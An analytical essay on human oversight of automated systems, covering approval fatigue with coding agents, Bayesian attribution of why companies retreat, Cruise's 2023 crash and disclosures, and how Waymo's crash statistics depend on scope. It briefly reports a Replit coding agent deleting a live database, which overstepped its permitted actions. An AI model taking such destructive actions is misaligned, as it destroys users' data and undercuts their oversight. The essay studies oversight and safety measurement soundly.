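An approval step makes an agent safer only if the person approving reads the request and can recognise a bad one. Decades of research on automation, from aircraft cockpits to hospitals, have found that people check a system less carefully when it is usually right. Doctors override most automated drug warnings, partly because so many are irrelevant. In experiments, people searching images for a target are more likely to miss it when targets are rare. Most of this evidence comes from other kinds of work, so it can't give an error rate for people supervising coding agents, but there's little reason to expect them to be an exception.

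Routine clicking could let many more dangerous requests through. Suppose an agent asks for approval 100 times a day and one request in 1,000 would do damage. The user sees a dangerous request about every ten days. If the user catches nine in ten of these, one gets through roughly every 100 days. If weeks of routine clicking reduce that to three in ten, one gets through about every two weeks. A company that responds to an incident by requiring approval for trivial actions could make this worse, because dangerous requests become a smaller share of what the user sees.

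People also have to know which mode they are in. In another thread on Replit's forum, *Plan vs Build in the new Replit UI*, users complained that the only sign of Plan mode was a change of colour, which one user couldn't see on a phone with its night setting on.

Companies could measure how well approvals work by planting errors. A customer might insert 20 requests to delete the wrong test file among a month's ordinary requests and count how many the staff reject. If they reject 14, the catch rate is 70 percent, although with so few tests the true rate could be from about 46 to 88 percent. The median approval time is easier to collect and also useful, since nobody can review a long code change in two seconds.

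The content of an approval request also matters. Before Replit changes a live database, it points out what data the user might lose and offers a temporary copy of the app for testing the change. That gives a careful user far more information than a button marked "Approve". But Replit sells its agent to people who can't write code, and some of them won't know whether their customers need the column the agent is about to remove.

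## Weighing the explanations when causes are mixed

Replit separated its databases within days of its agent deleting one, and little evidence pointed to any cause but safety. Many retreats are harder to explain because several possible causes, such as a crash, a lawsuit and layoffs, occur within a few months. Bayes' rule, a formula from probability theory, can help in these cases. An analyst who uses it must state how strongly each clue favours each explanation, so a reader who disagrees can see exactly where.

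### A thousand imaginary retreats

In an invented example of 1,000 scope reductions, safety was the main cause of 400, liability of 300 and economics of 300. The shares 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 are the priors, the probabilities an analyst assigns to each cause before looking at the evidence in a particular case.

Suppose a company restricted its service one day after a series of incidents, and the restriction matched them. Perhaps only 60 percent of safety retreats look like this, because some companies take weeks to decide and some incidents never become public. Perhaps 30 percent of liability retreats look the same, since an incident also brings the threat of a lawsuit. About 5 percent of economic retreats might look the same by coincidence. Statisticians call these figures (0.6, 0.3 and 0.05) likelihoods, meaning the probability of seeing the clue if a given explanation is true.

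The clue therefore appears in 240 safety retreats, 90 liability retreats and 15 economic ones. Safety accounts for about 70 percent of these 345 retreats.

The company then lifts the restriction after a software fix. If the likelihoods of this are 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2, the same arithmetic applies to the remaining 345 retreats.

| | Safety | Liability | Economics | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All retreats | 400 | 300 | 300 | 1,000 |
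| Restricted one day after matching incidents | 240 | 90 | 15 | 345 |
| Share of those | 0.70 | 0.26 | 0.04 | |
| Also lifted after a software fix | 168 | 27 | 3 | 198 |
| Share of those | 0.85 | 0.14 | 0.02 | |

Bayes' rule does this without the imaginary retreats. The probability of each explanation after a clue is its prior times its likelihood, divided by the sum of those products for all the explanations. For the safety explanation, given the one-day gap, that is (0.4 × 0.6) / (0.4 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.05), or 0.24 / 0.345, about 0.70. The result becomes the prior for the next clue.

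Only the ratios between the likelihoods matter. If the one-day gap were ten times rarer under every explanation, with likelihoods of 0.06, 0.03 and 0.005, the answer would still be 0.70. Even a striking clue does not change the probabilities if it is equally likely under all three explanations.

### How far to trust the 0.85

The two clues are not independent. A company that pulled its cars because it feared a lawsuit would also be wise to wait for a fix, since a second crash with the old software would look terrible in court. If 60 percent of such companies wait, instead of 30 percent, the probability that safety was the reason comes to 0.75. Treating related clues as independent is probably the easiest way to become overconfident with this method.

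The choice of priors also needs to be justified. An analyst who already knew of a bitter contract dispute might start with 0.1 for safety, 0.6 for liability and 0.3 for economics. The same clues would then leave liability ahead, at 0.55 to 0.42. Priors drawn from a tally of past retreats in press coverage will exaggerate the share that safety caused, because the press reports crashes but rarely unprofitable routes.

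The categories also refer to the main cause, so 0.85 for safety doesn't mean that liability played no part. Suppose the analyst adds a fourth explanation, in which the company would have reduced the scope only if it faced both a hazard and a legal threat. The priors might be 0.3 for safety alone, 0.2 for liability alone, 0.3 for economics and 0.2 for the combination. If the likelihood of each clue under the combination is 0.7, the posterior probabilities are 0.51 for safety alone and 0.40 for the combination. The legal threat now looks much more important on the same evidence.

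In a real case, it's usually better to leave out precise figures. An analyst can often justify saying that a clue is several times more likely under one explanation than another, but can seldom justify saying whether it is three times or eight times more likely.

### Cruise after the October 2023 crash

On the evening of October 2, 2023, a Nissan with a human driver hit a woman in a San Francisco crosswalk and threw her into the path of a robotaxi from Cruise, General Motors' self-driving company. The robotaxi braked but hit her, then dragged her about 20 feet. According to Cruise's summary of an engineering firm's analysis, the robotaxi's software had wrongly classified the collision as a side impact, so the car tried to pull over instead of staying where it was.

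Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate what its staff had told regulators, and filed the firm's report with the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC). The lawyers found that more than 100 employees had learned of the dragging before Cruise met NHTSA and the California DMV on the morning of October 3 (Cruise, 2024). In those meetings Cruise played, or tried to play, a 45-second video that showed the dragging. Connection problems probably disrupted playback, and nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging. That afternoon city officials watched the same video without interruptions, noticed the car move off again and asked about it.

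NHTSA received a copy of the video within hours, but the CPUC did not receive one until October 19. A Cruise employee recalled offering to show it on October 3, but the CPUC analyst on the call denied that.

The lawyers concluded that the evidence so far did not establish an intent to mislead. That conclusion deserves some caution because the lawyers were working for Cruise and GM, they didn't interview the regulators, and a forensic review could not determine which video the DMV had seen. By December 2024 Cruise had agreed to pay a $500,000 fine for lying about the dragging, according to AP's *GM to retreat from robotaxis and stop funding its Cruise autonomous vehicle unit* (2024).

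### A different leading cause at each stage

On October 24, 2023, the California DMV suspended Cruise's permits for driverless service and driverless testing. Its *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) lists four legal grounds. Based on the statement and the text of the order, two grounds concern how the car behaved and two concern what Cruise had told the department or left out.

Safety therefore explains part of the suspension, and a regulator's loss of trust explains the rest. That loss of trust doesn't clearly fit any of the three categories. This is a general weakness of Bayes' rule, which divides all the probability among the listed explanations even if the right one isn't among them.

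The lawyers blamed the suspension on a "self-inflicted wound" in how Cruise dealt with its regulators. They had some evidence. On October 16, after the DMV had the full video, one of its officials was still talking about closing out the incident before moving on to Cruise's expansion plans. A week later, a consultant for Cruise heard through the governor's office that the department was furious because it didn't believe it had been shown the whole video. But both accounts come from Cruise's side. The lawyers had also excluded the safety of the cars from their review, so they couldn't judge how much any safety problems had contributed. If Cruise had explained the dragging on October 3, the DMV might have restricted its cars sooner.

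Cruise stopped its driverless service in every market that same week. This fits a safety cause, since its cars elsewhere could have made the same error, but the timing fits much less well. Cruise's leaders had known about the dragging since the morning after the crash, yet they kept the service running for three more weeks and stopped only after the suspension. That delay is much more likely if regulators' anger prompted the pause than if the hazard did. Cruise told NHTSA in an October 27 email that it wanted to rebuild public trust and that no new incident had prompted the pause.

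The pause also expanded beyond what the hazard required. Cruise at first kept its cars running with monitors, then stopped those too, along with cars that employees were driving by hand. A fault in how the software responds to a collision does not explain why Cruise stopped the manually driven cars. Its stated reason, that it wanted time to examine its processes, fits better.

The best evidence of a safety cause came on November 2, when Cruise filed a recall report covering 950 driving systems. In it, Cruise described the fault and said it could recur if a car hit a pedestrian lying low in its path. The company had developed an update that would have kept the car still on October 2, and promised to install it before driverless service resumed.

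Driverless service never resumed, although Cruise put some cars back on the road in 2024 with monitors at the wheel. If the software fault had been the only obstacle, the fix should have brought the service back. But the DMV still had to approve Cruise's return, and the Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission were both investigating, as Fortune (2024) reported. The CPUC case alone could have brought a $1.5 million fine, and Cruise offered to pay $75,000. Those sums were tiny for GM, and losing the permit and a year of driverless service cost far more than any fine.

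In December 2024 GM announced that it would stop funding Cruise's robotaxis. It cited growing competition and the "considerable time and resources" needed to expand the business, and expected to save more than $1 billion a year (GM, 2024). GM had spent nearly $10 billion on Cruise since 2016 (IoT World Today, *GM Stops Funding Cruise Self-Driving Taxis*). Mary Barra, GM's chief executive, told analysts that building and running a robotaxi business would take "quite a bit of capital" (RetailWire, *General Motors Abandons Cruise Robotaxi Plans*, 2024).

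| Stage | Leading explanation | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| California suspension, October 24, 2023 | Safety and lost trust together | Whether the DMV would have acted on the fault alone |
| National pause, later that week | Lost trust and legal pressure | Cars in other markets could make the same error |
| Recall, November 2 | Safety | Very little |
| No driverless service after the fix | Lost trust and legal pressure, with cost growing in importance | What GM was discussing privately |
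| End of funding, December 10, 2024 | Economics | How much of the cost came from the crash |

The crash contributed to GM's decision but does not explain the whole sequence. GM kept funding Cruise for more than 14 months after the crash, and its stake rose from about 79 to about 90 percent, so the crash was evidently not enough to make it leave. Even a robotaxi company with a spotless record would have needed a lot of capital. But Cruise's competitors expanded that year while Cruise had no driverless service, so some of the competition GM complained of resulted from the crash and Cruise's handling of it. Without the crash, GM would probably have kept going for longer, but whether it would still be running robotaxis is unknown.

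GM's internal papers from late 2023 would help in weighing the financial explanation, but the lawyers' report doesn't draw on them. The legal scholar Smith (2024), in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)*, points out that the report quotes Cruise's internal discussions at length but contains nothing about GM's, though GM was also a client. An analyst who relied on the report would find plenty of evidence about Cruise's dealings with regulators and almost none about money, and could easily conclude that money hardly mattered in 2023.

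### Where the remote staff fit

The investigation couldn't establish exactly what Cruise's remote assistance team in Arizona saw that evening, according to Fortune (2024). In interviews Cruise conducted about ten days later, one operator described hearing the bumps and another recalled the car already pulling over.

Remote staff had almost no chance of preventing the dragging. Cruise told the DMV that they were connected when the car moved, but that the car made the decision itself and they gave input only after its final stop. The CPUC put the car's speed at 7 miles per hour. Dragging someone 20 feet at that speed takes about two seconds, or about four if the car accelerated steadily to it from a standstill. More staff would not have helped much, so staffing figures are weak evidence about the crash itself.

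Remote staffing figures would be much better evidence about GM's decision a year later. If every car had needed its own remote employee, payroll would have grown in proportion to the fleet, and the "resources" GM cited would partly have been spent on staff because the software couldn't yet operate without them. If one employee could serve 40 cars, labour would have been a minor cost and GM would have to have had another reason, such as the price of the vehicles. GM's announcement includes no staffing figure, so the economic explanation stands, but whether it is connected to safety remains unknown.

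### Why silence can be bad news

A company's silence about why it reduced a system's scope is weak evidence of which cause was responsible, because all three give it reasons to keep quiet. It may still indicate how bad the withheld information is. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, and Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, explained why buyers should assume the worst about a seller who withholds information.

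In an invented example, every robotaxi company has a safety score from 1 to 5, each equally likely, and can publish it or say nothing, but can't lie. If nobody publishes, customers assume the average of 3. Companies with a 4 or a 5 therefore publish to show they are better than that. The silent companies now have scores of 1, 2 or 3, so customers lower their guess to 2. Companies with a 3 then publish as well, which lowers the guess to 1.5, and companies with a 2 do the same. Only companies with a 1 have no reason to publish, and customers who understand this treat silence as a 1.

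Economists call this unravelling. It depends on customers knowing that the company has a score, the company being able to publish it cheaply, and customers being able to trust what it publishes.

*Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) offers two theories of why managers might nevertheless stay quiet. In the better-known one, outsiders can't be sure that the managers know anything. Suppose 50 of 100 companies have never measured their score, and the other 50 are spread evenly over scores from 1 to 5, with ten at each. The 50 without a score have to stay silent, and the 20 with a 1 or a 2 can hide among them. If the unmeasured companies would average 3, the 70 silent companies average (50 × 3 + 10 × 1 + 10 × 2) / 70, or about 2.6. A company with a 2 therefore gains by staying silent, while one with a 3 still publishes.

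Silence is a worse sign when a company almost certainly knows its score. If only ten of the 100 companies hadn't measured theirs, a company with a low score would find it much harder to pass for one of them. Companies with a 2 would publish, and customers would estimate the silent companies' scores at about 1.7.

Cruise's conduct shows how quickly the explanation for an omission can change. At 12:53 AM on October 3, the company posted a press statement that didn't mention that its car had dragged a pedestrian. The lawyers concluded that the people who wrote it didn't know. At 3:45 AM an engineer described the dragging in a company-wide channel, and leaders discussed it at 6:00 and 6:45. By the time Cruise met the DMV at 11:30, ignorance could no longer plausibly explain the same omission.

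An outsider that morning couldn't have known about the 3:45 message. But a car with nine cameras records its own crash, so a regulator could reasonably assume that Cruise would soon know what had happened. A company is much more likely to be unaware of something like a rare software fault that has never caused an incident.

Dye's excuse for silence, that a company may not have the information, does not apply to the seven companies that refused to tell Senator Markey how often their remote staff intervene. They all admit to having such figures or describe them in enough detail to show that they do. By the unravelling argument, the company with the lowest rate should have published it, unless publication would help competitors as much as some of the seven claimed. Their silence would be more suspicious if they also refused to give the figures to a regulator in confidence.

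### Whether people notice what is missing

Silence can also be advantageous because the audience fails to draw the obvious conclusion. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested this in the laboratory with a simple game much like the example of the safety scores. A sender had private information and chose whether to disclose it, and a receiver had to act on what was disclosed or on the sender's silence. The experimenters also asked players what they believed the others would do.

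Senders disclosed good information and withheld bad information, as a manager would if the audience were too trusting. Many receivers were too trusting. Their actions and stated beliefs showed too little suspicion of undisclosed information unless they got repeated feedback on how their guesses had turned out. The senders' beliefs about the receivers were accurate on average and closely related to how much the senders withheld. So the senders withheld bad information because they correctly expected receivers not to be suspicious enough, not because they misunderstood the game.

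A laboratory game is very different from a robotaxi company's disclosures. The players knew that the sender was withholding something, but passengers often don't know when a company is, which probably makes them even less suspicious. Passengers also get hardly any feedback, and news such as Waymo's April 2026 freeway restriction can reach them weeks late.

Regulators deal with the same companies again and again, so they should learn faster. At the October 3 meeting, Cruise's staff expected regulators to ask about anything that wasn't clear, but the California Highway Patrol officials there didn't know there was anything to ask about. Two weeks later, one of them told Cruise that they felt "punked". After that, they were presumably less inclined to rely on a video without an explanation.

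Analysts can guard against omissions by listing what a company would normally be expected to disclose, such as the number of incidents or the date of a fix, before they read its statement. A missing number is much harder to notice after reading a well-written statement.

### Whether suspicion discourages caution

The committee behind Rule 407 feared that using precautions as evidence of fault would discourage people from taking them. The same objection applies to drawing strong conclusions from a company's pauses and silences.

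Suppose a company finds a hazard in its cars. If it pauses and explains why, it loses $10 million in business. If it carries on and says nothing, there is a 30 percent chance that somebody finds out, which would cost it $50 million, so the expected cost is $15 million. Pausing is the better choice even for a manager who cares only about money. But if the public treats the pause as a confession that the company had been reckless all along, and the cost of pausing rises to $20 million, that manager can expect to save $5 million by leaving the cars on the road.

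Cruise's internal messages are some evidence that unfair suspicion can make a company less open. The first news reports blamed the robotaxi for the crash and, like a fire department statement before them, didn't mention the Nissan. One executive wrote that Cruise was "under siege", and another thought it naive to expect "media and enemies" not to attack the company. The lawyers concluded that this preoccupation with correcting the story led Cruise to emphasise the Nissan and omit the dragging. Later coverage may have been careless too. Luu read five news stories about the lawyers' report and suspected that four were written by people who hadn't read it. Companies that expect such coverage whatever they disclose have less reason to be open.

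But the unfair early reports don't excuse what followed. Cruise could have corrected the story about the Nissan and described the dragging in the same conversation. The DMV's complaint about disclosure was that Cruise had left something out, and nobody faulted the company for later pausing its cars.

A retreat after incidents is usually bad news about the system, because it suggests a hazard that people outside the company may not have known about, but it can be good news about the company. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that half of the companies that find a serious fault are careful, and that careful companies retreat 80 percent of the time and careless ones 20 percent. Then 80 percent of those that retreat are careful, compared with 20 percent of those that carry on.

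How much credit a company gets should depend on who acted first. The strongest evidence of care is a company stopping before any regulator asks and explaining the hazard while it is still investigating. Stopping on the day of an order is much weaker evidence, since the company may have had no choice. Aurora is harder to judge because PACCAR asked for the observer, so the move is better evidence of PACCAR's caution than of Aurora's.

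In the example of the hidden hazard, the public can restore the incentive to pause without ignoring what a pause reveals. If discovery cost the company $80 million instead of $50 million, carrying on would have an expected cost of $24 million, and pausing would again be cheaper, even at $20 million. Raising the chance of discovery above 40 percent would have the same effect if discovery still cost $50 million.

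## Restating the safety claim after a retreat

After a company retreats, for whatever reason, its old safety figures describe a service it no longer runs. A crash rate applies to a particular scope, software version and level of human help. If one of these changes, the rate can change too, even when the cars handle every situation as well as before.

### How leaving a road changes the average

A fleet's overall incident rate is the sum of each condition's rate multiplied by that condition's share of the exposure. For a fleet that uses two types of road:

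overall rate = (share on streets × street rate) + (share on freeways × freeway rate)

Suppose the fleet drives 90 percent of its miles on city streets and 10 percent on freeways, and has 1 incident per million miles on city streets and 3 on freeways. Its overall rate is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3, or 1.2 incidents per million miles. If it stops driving on freeways, the rate drops to 1.0. The company could truthfully announce a 17 percent fall, although its cars drive no better.

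The same arithmetic can hide a real improvement. If the company halves its freeway rate to 1.5 and then returns to freeways, its overall rate rises from 1.0 to 1.05. Someone following only the overall rate would conclude that the cars had become worse.

Passengers who used the freeway still need to get to the airport, so some of the risk moves to other roads. Over 100 million miles, the original fleet would have 120 incidents. If its 10 million freeway miles were dropped and not replaced, it would have 90. If they were replaced by 13 million street miles, because the street route is longer, it would have 103. The rate is 1.0 incidents per million miles in both cases, so a company that changes its routes should also publish incidents per trip.

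Moving trips off the freeway can even increase the danger if the freeway was safer. Waymo's researchers found that across the 50 most populous US urban areas, human drivers' fatal crash rate was 2.3 times higher on surface streets than on freeways (Awan, 2026, *Waymo research*). At that ratio, replacing a 10-mile freeway trip with a 13-mile street trip would triple the risk of a fatal crash. A robotaxi's ratio could be very different, particularly if it drives into closed freeway lanes. Waymo's freeway pauses protected road workers, but nobody outside the company can tell whether the pauses made the average trip safer without separate freeway and street crash rates for its own cars.

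### Waymo's comparison with human drivers

Waymo publishes its crash record on a website called the Safety Impact hub. It reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, with 82 percent fewer crashes causing any injury than its human benchmark and 95 percent fewer causing serious injury or death.

| Area | Miles (millions) | Waymo injury crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Reduction |
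|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 0.56 | 1.95 | 71% |
| San Francisco | 82.4 | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.86 | 2.49 | 65% |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.52 | 3.25 | 84% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.81 | 6.44 | 87% |
| All five | 271.3 | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |

The bottom row uses the rate formula, with cities in place of road types. San Francisco accounts for 30 percent of the miles but more than half of the crashes expected from human drivers. Without it, the reduction would be about 73 percent, so if Waymo left San Francisco, its headline figure would eventually get worse even if its cars drove just as well everywhere else.

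Waymo makes the comparison in four steps:

1. It counts every crash of its driverless cars in which anyone was hurt, inside or outside the car and regardless of fault. The crashes come from the reports it must file with NHTSA.
2. For human drivers, it takes police-reported injury crashes and estimates of miles driven in the same counties. It includes only passenger vehicles and leaves out freeways.
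3. It raises the human figure to allow for the estimated 32 percent of injury crashes that nobody reports to the police.
4. It gives more weight to the parts of each city where its own cars drive most, because dense areas tend to have more crashes.

The third step is the easiest to test. If 32 percent of injury crashes are missing from the police figures, the unadjusted benchmark was about 2.6 crashes per million miles. Waymo's reduction against that benchmark would still be 74 percent, so the adjustment can explain only part of the advantage.

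Waymo's latest research also compares its cars with human drivers at the same hour and day of the week. Waymo estimates that its cars had 359 fewer injury crashes across 127 million miles than human drivers would have had, and 53 percent of that difference came between 8 PM and 4 AM, according to Awan. A company with this pattern would lose much of its measured advantage if it stopped driving at night, so cutting hours can matter as much as cutting roads.

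The hub has no separate freeway result. Waymo says it has too few freeway miles for a statistical comparison and plans to publish one when it has enough. The hub doesn't make clear whether the 271.3 million miles include freeway driving, but this probably makes little difference to the 82 percent reduction. If 5 percent of the miles were on freeways and produced no injuries, removing them would lower the reduction to about 81 percent.

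*Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) reports that, before the November pause, Waymo used freeways in five of its 13 operating areas. The crash comparison on the hub also covers five areas, but it includes Atlanta, which had no freeway service, and leaves out Miami, which did.

### Independent checks

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by car insurers, made its own comparison for 2021 to 2024. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the crash reports that companies had sent to NHTSA and judged which crashes a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Over about 50 million miles, Waymo's driverless cars had 68 percent fewer such crashes than human drivers (95 percent confidence interval: 60 to 75 percent) and 81 percent fewer injury crashes. The study also left out freeways,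 which Waymo's driverless cars didn't use in those years.

The 81 percent and Waymo's 82 percent come from very different underlying rates. Teoh and colleagues' human benchmark is 1.49 injury crashes per million miles, less than half of Waymo's benchmark of 3.77. They used whole urban areas and made no allowance for unreported human crashes. To compensate, they removed Waymo's more trivial crashes, which lowered Waymo's injury rate to 0.28. Their result also rests on only 14 Waymo injury crashes. Two methods with different weaknesses both found a large advantage, which is good evidence that it exists, but the match to within one percentage point is probably luck.

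Comparing Waymo's own 0.67 with the study's 1.49 would give a misleading reduction of only 55 percent, because Waymo's figure includes minor crashes that the study's figure for people leaves out.

Another criticism is that an empty car has no occupants to injure. Of the 64 driverless Waymo crashes that Teoh and colleagues counted as worth reporting, 31 involved an empty Waymo. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, studied crashes from several companies that were serious enough to cause an injury, a tow or an airbag deployment. Somebody was hurt in 66 percent of the human crashes but only 28 percent of the driverless ones. Excluding empty robotaxis raised the driverless figure to 44 percent, so empty cars explained about 42 percent of the gap. That 42 percent applies only to the difference in how often a crash hurts someone, not to Waymo's overall advantage.

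Waymo's reply is fairly convincing. The airbags in Waymo's cars deploy whether or not anyone is aboard, and the cars had 82 percent fewer crashes in which any vehicle's airbag deployed. If empty seats explained most of the injury result, the airbag result should have been much weaker.

Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Fortune that Waymo keeps changing its software and vehicles, so old miles may describe a different system (interview reported in Sataua (2026), *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*). The airbag data can't solve this problem. Waymo pools every software version because splitting the data would leave too few crashes in each part. It points out that recent miles make up most of the total, and more than a third do seem to come from the first half of 2026. But the record stops on June 30, one day after the last car received the June freeway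 fix, so it contains almost no data on the software that drove into closed lanes in the autumn.

The same record measures the cars and their remote staff together. If Waymo halved the staff or gave them a bigger role, the 82 percent figure would describe the old arrangement. Waymo doesn't publish how often its staff intervene, so it is hard to judge how much this matters.

As Teoh and colleagues acknowledge, even a perfect comparison with human drivers would leave open whether the cars are safe enough, because the human average includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) quotes the institute's president, David Harkey, as saying that the cars are safer than human drivers "on a limited scale". He also warned that the current data system isn't good enough to continuously monitor a large expansion.

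### How the crash record and the freeway ban can both be right

California's DMV called Waymo's freeway driving an "imminent hazard" less than two months after Waymo had announced the 82 percent figure. Waymo's figure covers injuries through June and uses a human benchmark from ordinary streets, while the DMV was responding to cars that entered closed freeway lanes in the autumn. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from those entries, so they would not raise an injury rate even if a car came close to a road crew.

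Even if the luck ran out and Waymo's cars began injuring road workers, their average injury crash rate over 271 million miles would barely change. The cars had about 182 injury crashes in that distance, against roughly 1,024 expected from human drivers. Ten more, each injuring a road worker, would lower the reduction from 82 to 81 percent. The figure for serious injuries is more sensitive because there were only about three such crashes, against 58 expected. If the ten additional crashes were all serious, that reduction would fall from 95 to 78 percent.

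The Next Web's *Waymo issues its sixth recall after robotaxis drove into highway construction zones* argues that a robotaxi service wasn't ready for highways if it couldn't reliably detect cones and closure signs. A good injury record on city streets doesn't answer that criticism, but it would help to know how often the cars encountered freeway closures and how often they mishandled them.

### Thirteen entries and 10,000 construction zones a day

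In May, Waymo came close to giving such a count when it said its cars pass through more than 10,000 construction zones a day, SFist reported. Its June recall report to NHTSA lists 13 entries into freeway construction zones over 38 days. At 10,000 passes a day, the cars would have made 380,000 passes in that time, or about 3.4 entries per 100,000 passes.

That apparently tiny error rate compares 13 entries, all on freeways, with 380,000 passes that include city streets. The useful denominator is the number of freeway construction zones the cars encountered, which Waymo hasn't published. The table shows how much the error rate depends on that number.

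| Share of passes on freeways (assumed) | Freeway passes in 38 days | Entries per 100,000 passes | Roughly one entry in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 380,000 | 3.4 | 29,000 passes |
| 10% | 38,000 | 34 | 2,900 passes |
| 1% | 3,800 | 342 | 290 passes |

The first row is certainly wrong, and the other two are only guesses. Freeway trips were available only to some passengers in a few cities, and Waymo restricted freeway driving for part of the period, so a small freeway share is plausible.

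The numerator is uncertain too. Waymo told NHTSA that it had considered "these and other events" before stopping freeway service in May, so there may have been more than 13 entries. Twelve of the 13 happened on two days. If several cars drove into the same closure, they were repeating one mistake, but a rate per pass counts each entry as a separate failure.

Counting distinct closures would be more informative. If Waymo's cars met 200 freeway closures in those 38 days and entered four of them, the software failed at 2 percent of sites, whether one car or seven drove into each. An outsider would want both numbers, because the count of sites shows how often the software mishandles a layout, and the count of cars shows how quickly the company notices and reroutes the rest of the fleet. Waymo would also need a figure for human drivers, who sometimes drive into closed lanes too.

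### How many miles a claim needs

*Driving to Safety* (Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock, RAND Corporation, 2016) calculates how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they killed fewer people than human drivers did. The US rate was then about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. If the cars had the same rate, the chance of no deaths in *m* miles would be *e*^(−*rm*), where *r* is the rate per mile. That chance falls to 5 percent at 275 million miles, which is also the distance given by the rule of three.

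A fleet of 100 cars driving at 25 miles per hour, day and night, would need about twelve and a half years to cover that distance. Kalra and Paddock also found that estimating the death rate to within 20 percent would take about 8.8 billion miles. That precision requires observing about 96 deaths, the number expected over that many miles at the human rate.

Waymo has driven almost 275 million miles, and at its pace in the first half of 2026 it would drive that distance again in about 16 months. This doesn't settle whether its cars cause fewer deaths, because the 275 million miles would have to pass without a single death. Waymo says it still has too few miles to detect a significant difference in fatal crashes, so it reports deaths only together with serious injuries.

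Safety claims about more common events take far less driving to support. Waymo's human benchmarks are 3.77 injury crashes and 0.21 serious-injury crashes per million miles. A fleet with no such crashes could show, at 95 percent confidence, that its rate was below the injury benchmark after 0.8 million miles and below the serious-injury benchmark after about 14 million. Real fleets have crashes and so need more miles, but a company can still support a claim about injuries years before it can support one about deaths.

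A company must count its safety evidence afresh for each new condition. Suppose it drives 5 million freeway miles in its first year, and 1 percent of them pass through construction zones. It then has only 50,000 miles of evidence about those zones. If nothing went wrong in them, it could rule out only an error rate above one per 17,000 miles. A software fix shrinks the evidence further, because some of the 50,000 miles were driven on the old software.

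Starting from zero is too strict, though, because a car that can brake for a cyclist can still brake on a freeway. Insurers use a method called credibility weighting, which estimates the risk in a new place by combining the record there with the average from elsewhere. The new place's record gets the weight *w* / (*w* + *K*), where *w* is the exposure there and *K* is the exposure at which that record would get half the weight.

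If *K* is 10 million miles and a fleet has driven 2 million on freeways, its freeway record gets a weight of one-sixth. With 3 incidents per million miles on freeways and an average of 1 elsewhere, the estimated freeway rate is about 1.3. A company that quotes its overall average for a new type of road in effect gives that road's record no weight.

Jang (2026), in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, applied a version of this method to 648 Waymo crashes over 116 million miles in four metropolitan areas. The areas' own records got weights of only 0.12 to 0.46, so even there the estimates relied mostly on pooled data. Jang treats each software release as a change in the risk, and notes that data on any one version in any one place are scarce. The method also works only if the places are alike in the ways that affect the risk.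 An insurer can learn a lot from city streets about how a robotaxi brakes, but probably not much about whether it recognises a closed freeway ramp.

### Rewriting a broad claim

On September 24, 2026, Waymo wrote that "the data is unequivocal" and that at least 841 people had avoided injuries. The 841 is the number of injury crashes expected from human drivers minus the number Waymo's cars had, assuming at least one injured person per crash.

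The figure of 841 is a reasonable estimate, but "at least" is too strong. Without the adjustment for unreported human crashes, the difference would be about 514. The adjustment is sensible, but Waymo says a national estimate of unreported crashes may not fit its cities. The true number could be above or below 841.

The rest of the announcement gives the mileage, the five areas and the end date. It doesn't mention that the human benchmark leaves out freeways, that remote staff help the cars or that the record combines many software versions. A fuller version, updated for the November suspension, might read:

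Through June 2026, Waymo's cars drove 271 million miles without a human driver in and around Atlanta, Austin, Los Angeles, Phoenix and San Francisco. Remote staff could advise the cars, but Waymo has not published how often they did. Waymo estimates that its cars had 82 percent fewer crashes causing any injury than human drivers would have had over the same distance on non-freeway roads in those areas. The estimate combines all software versions used through June 2026. It includes no separate result for deaths or for freeways, where Waymo suspended driverless rides in November 2026.

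When freeway rides return, Waymo should update the last sentence with the new date and software version. Until it has driven enough freeway miles to publish a freeway result, it should keep the admission that it has none.

If five sentences are too long for a billboard, a company can use a shorter version that keeps most of the conditions: "Over 271 million miles through June 2026, mostly on city streets in five US areas, Waymo's remotely assisted cars had an estimated 82 percent fewer injury crashes than human drivers."
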